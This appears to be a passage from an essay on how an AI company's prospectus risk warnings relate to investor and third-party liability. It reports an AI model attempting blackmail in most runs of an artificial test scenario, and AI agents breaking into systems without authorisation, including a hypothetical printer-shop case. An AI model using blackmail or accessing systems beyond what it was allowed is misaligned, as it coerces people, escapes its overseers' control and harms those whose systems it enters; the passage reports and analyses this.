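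The blackmail warning is a harder example. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic presents "behaviour resembling blackmail" as a concern about future systems, not as something Claude does now. Yet its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one invented scenario. A shareholder's lawyer could argue that the risk had already appeared. Anthropic could reply that investors weren't misled, because the scenario was artificial and the company had published the result itself. That reply would probably succeed, but it depends on the system card being public.

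The objection is therefore right about general warnings but weaker against statements of fact, such as how many models broke in, for how long, and whether the company told the victims. If a lawsuit goes far enough, investors can check those statements against the company's internal records, and the company has to pay if the statements prove false.

A record for investors can also help other people. If an agent built on Claude later breaks into the printer shop, the shop's lawyer can use the prospectus to argue that Anthropic foresaw this kind of harm. Anthropic would answer that a general warning about unauthorised access doesn't mean it knew about this particular fault. The four earlier cases would weaken that answer, especially if the new break-in happened the same way.
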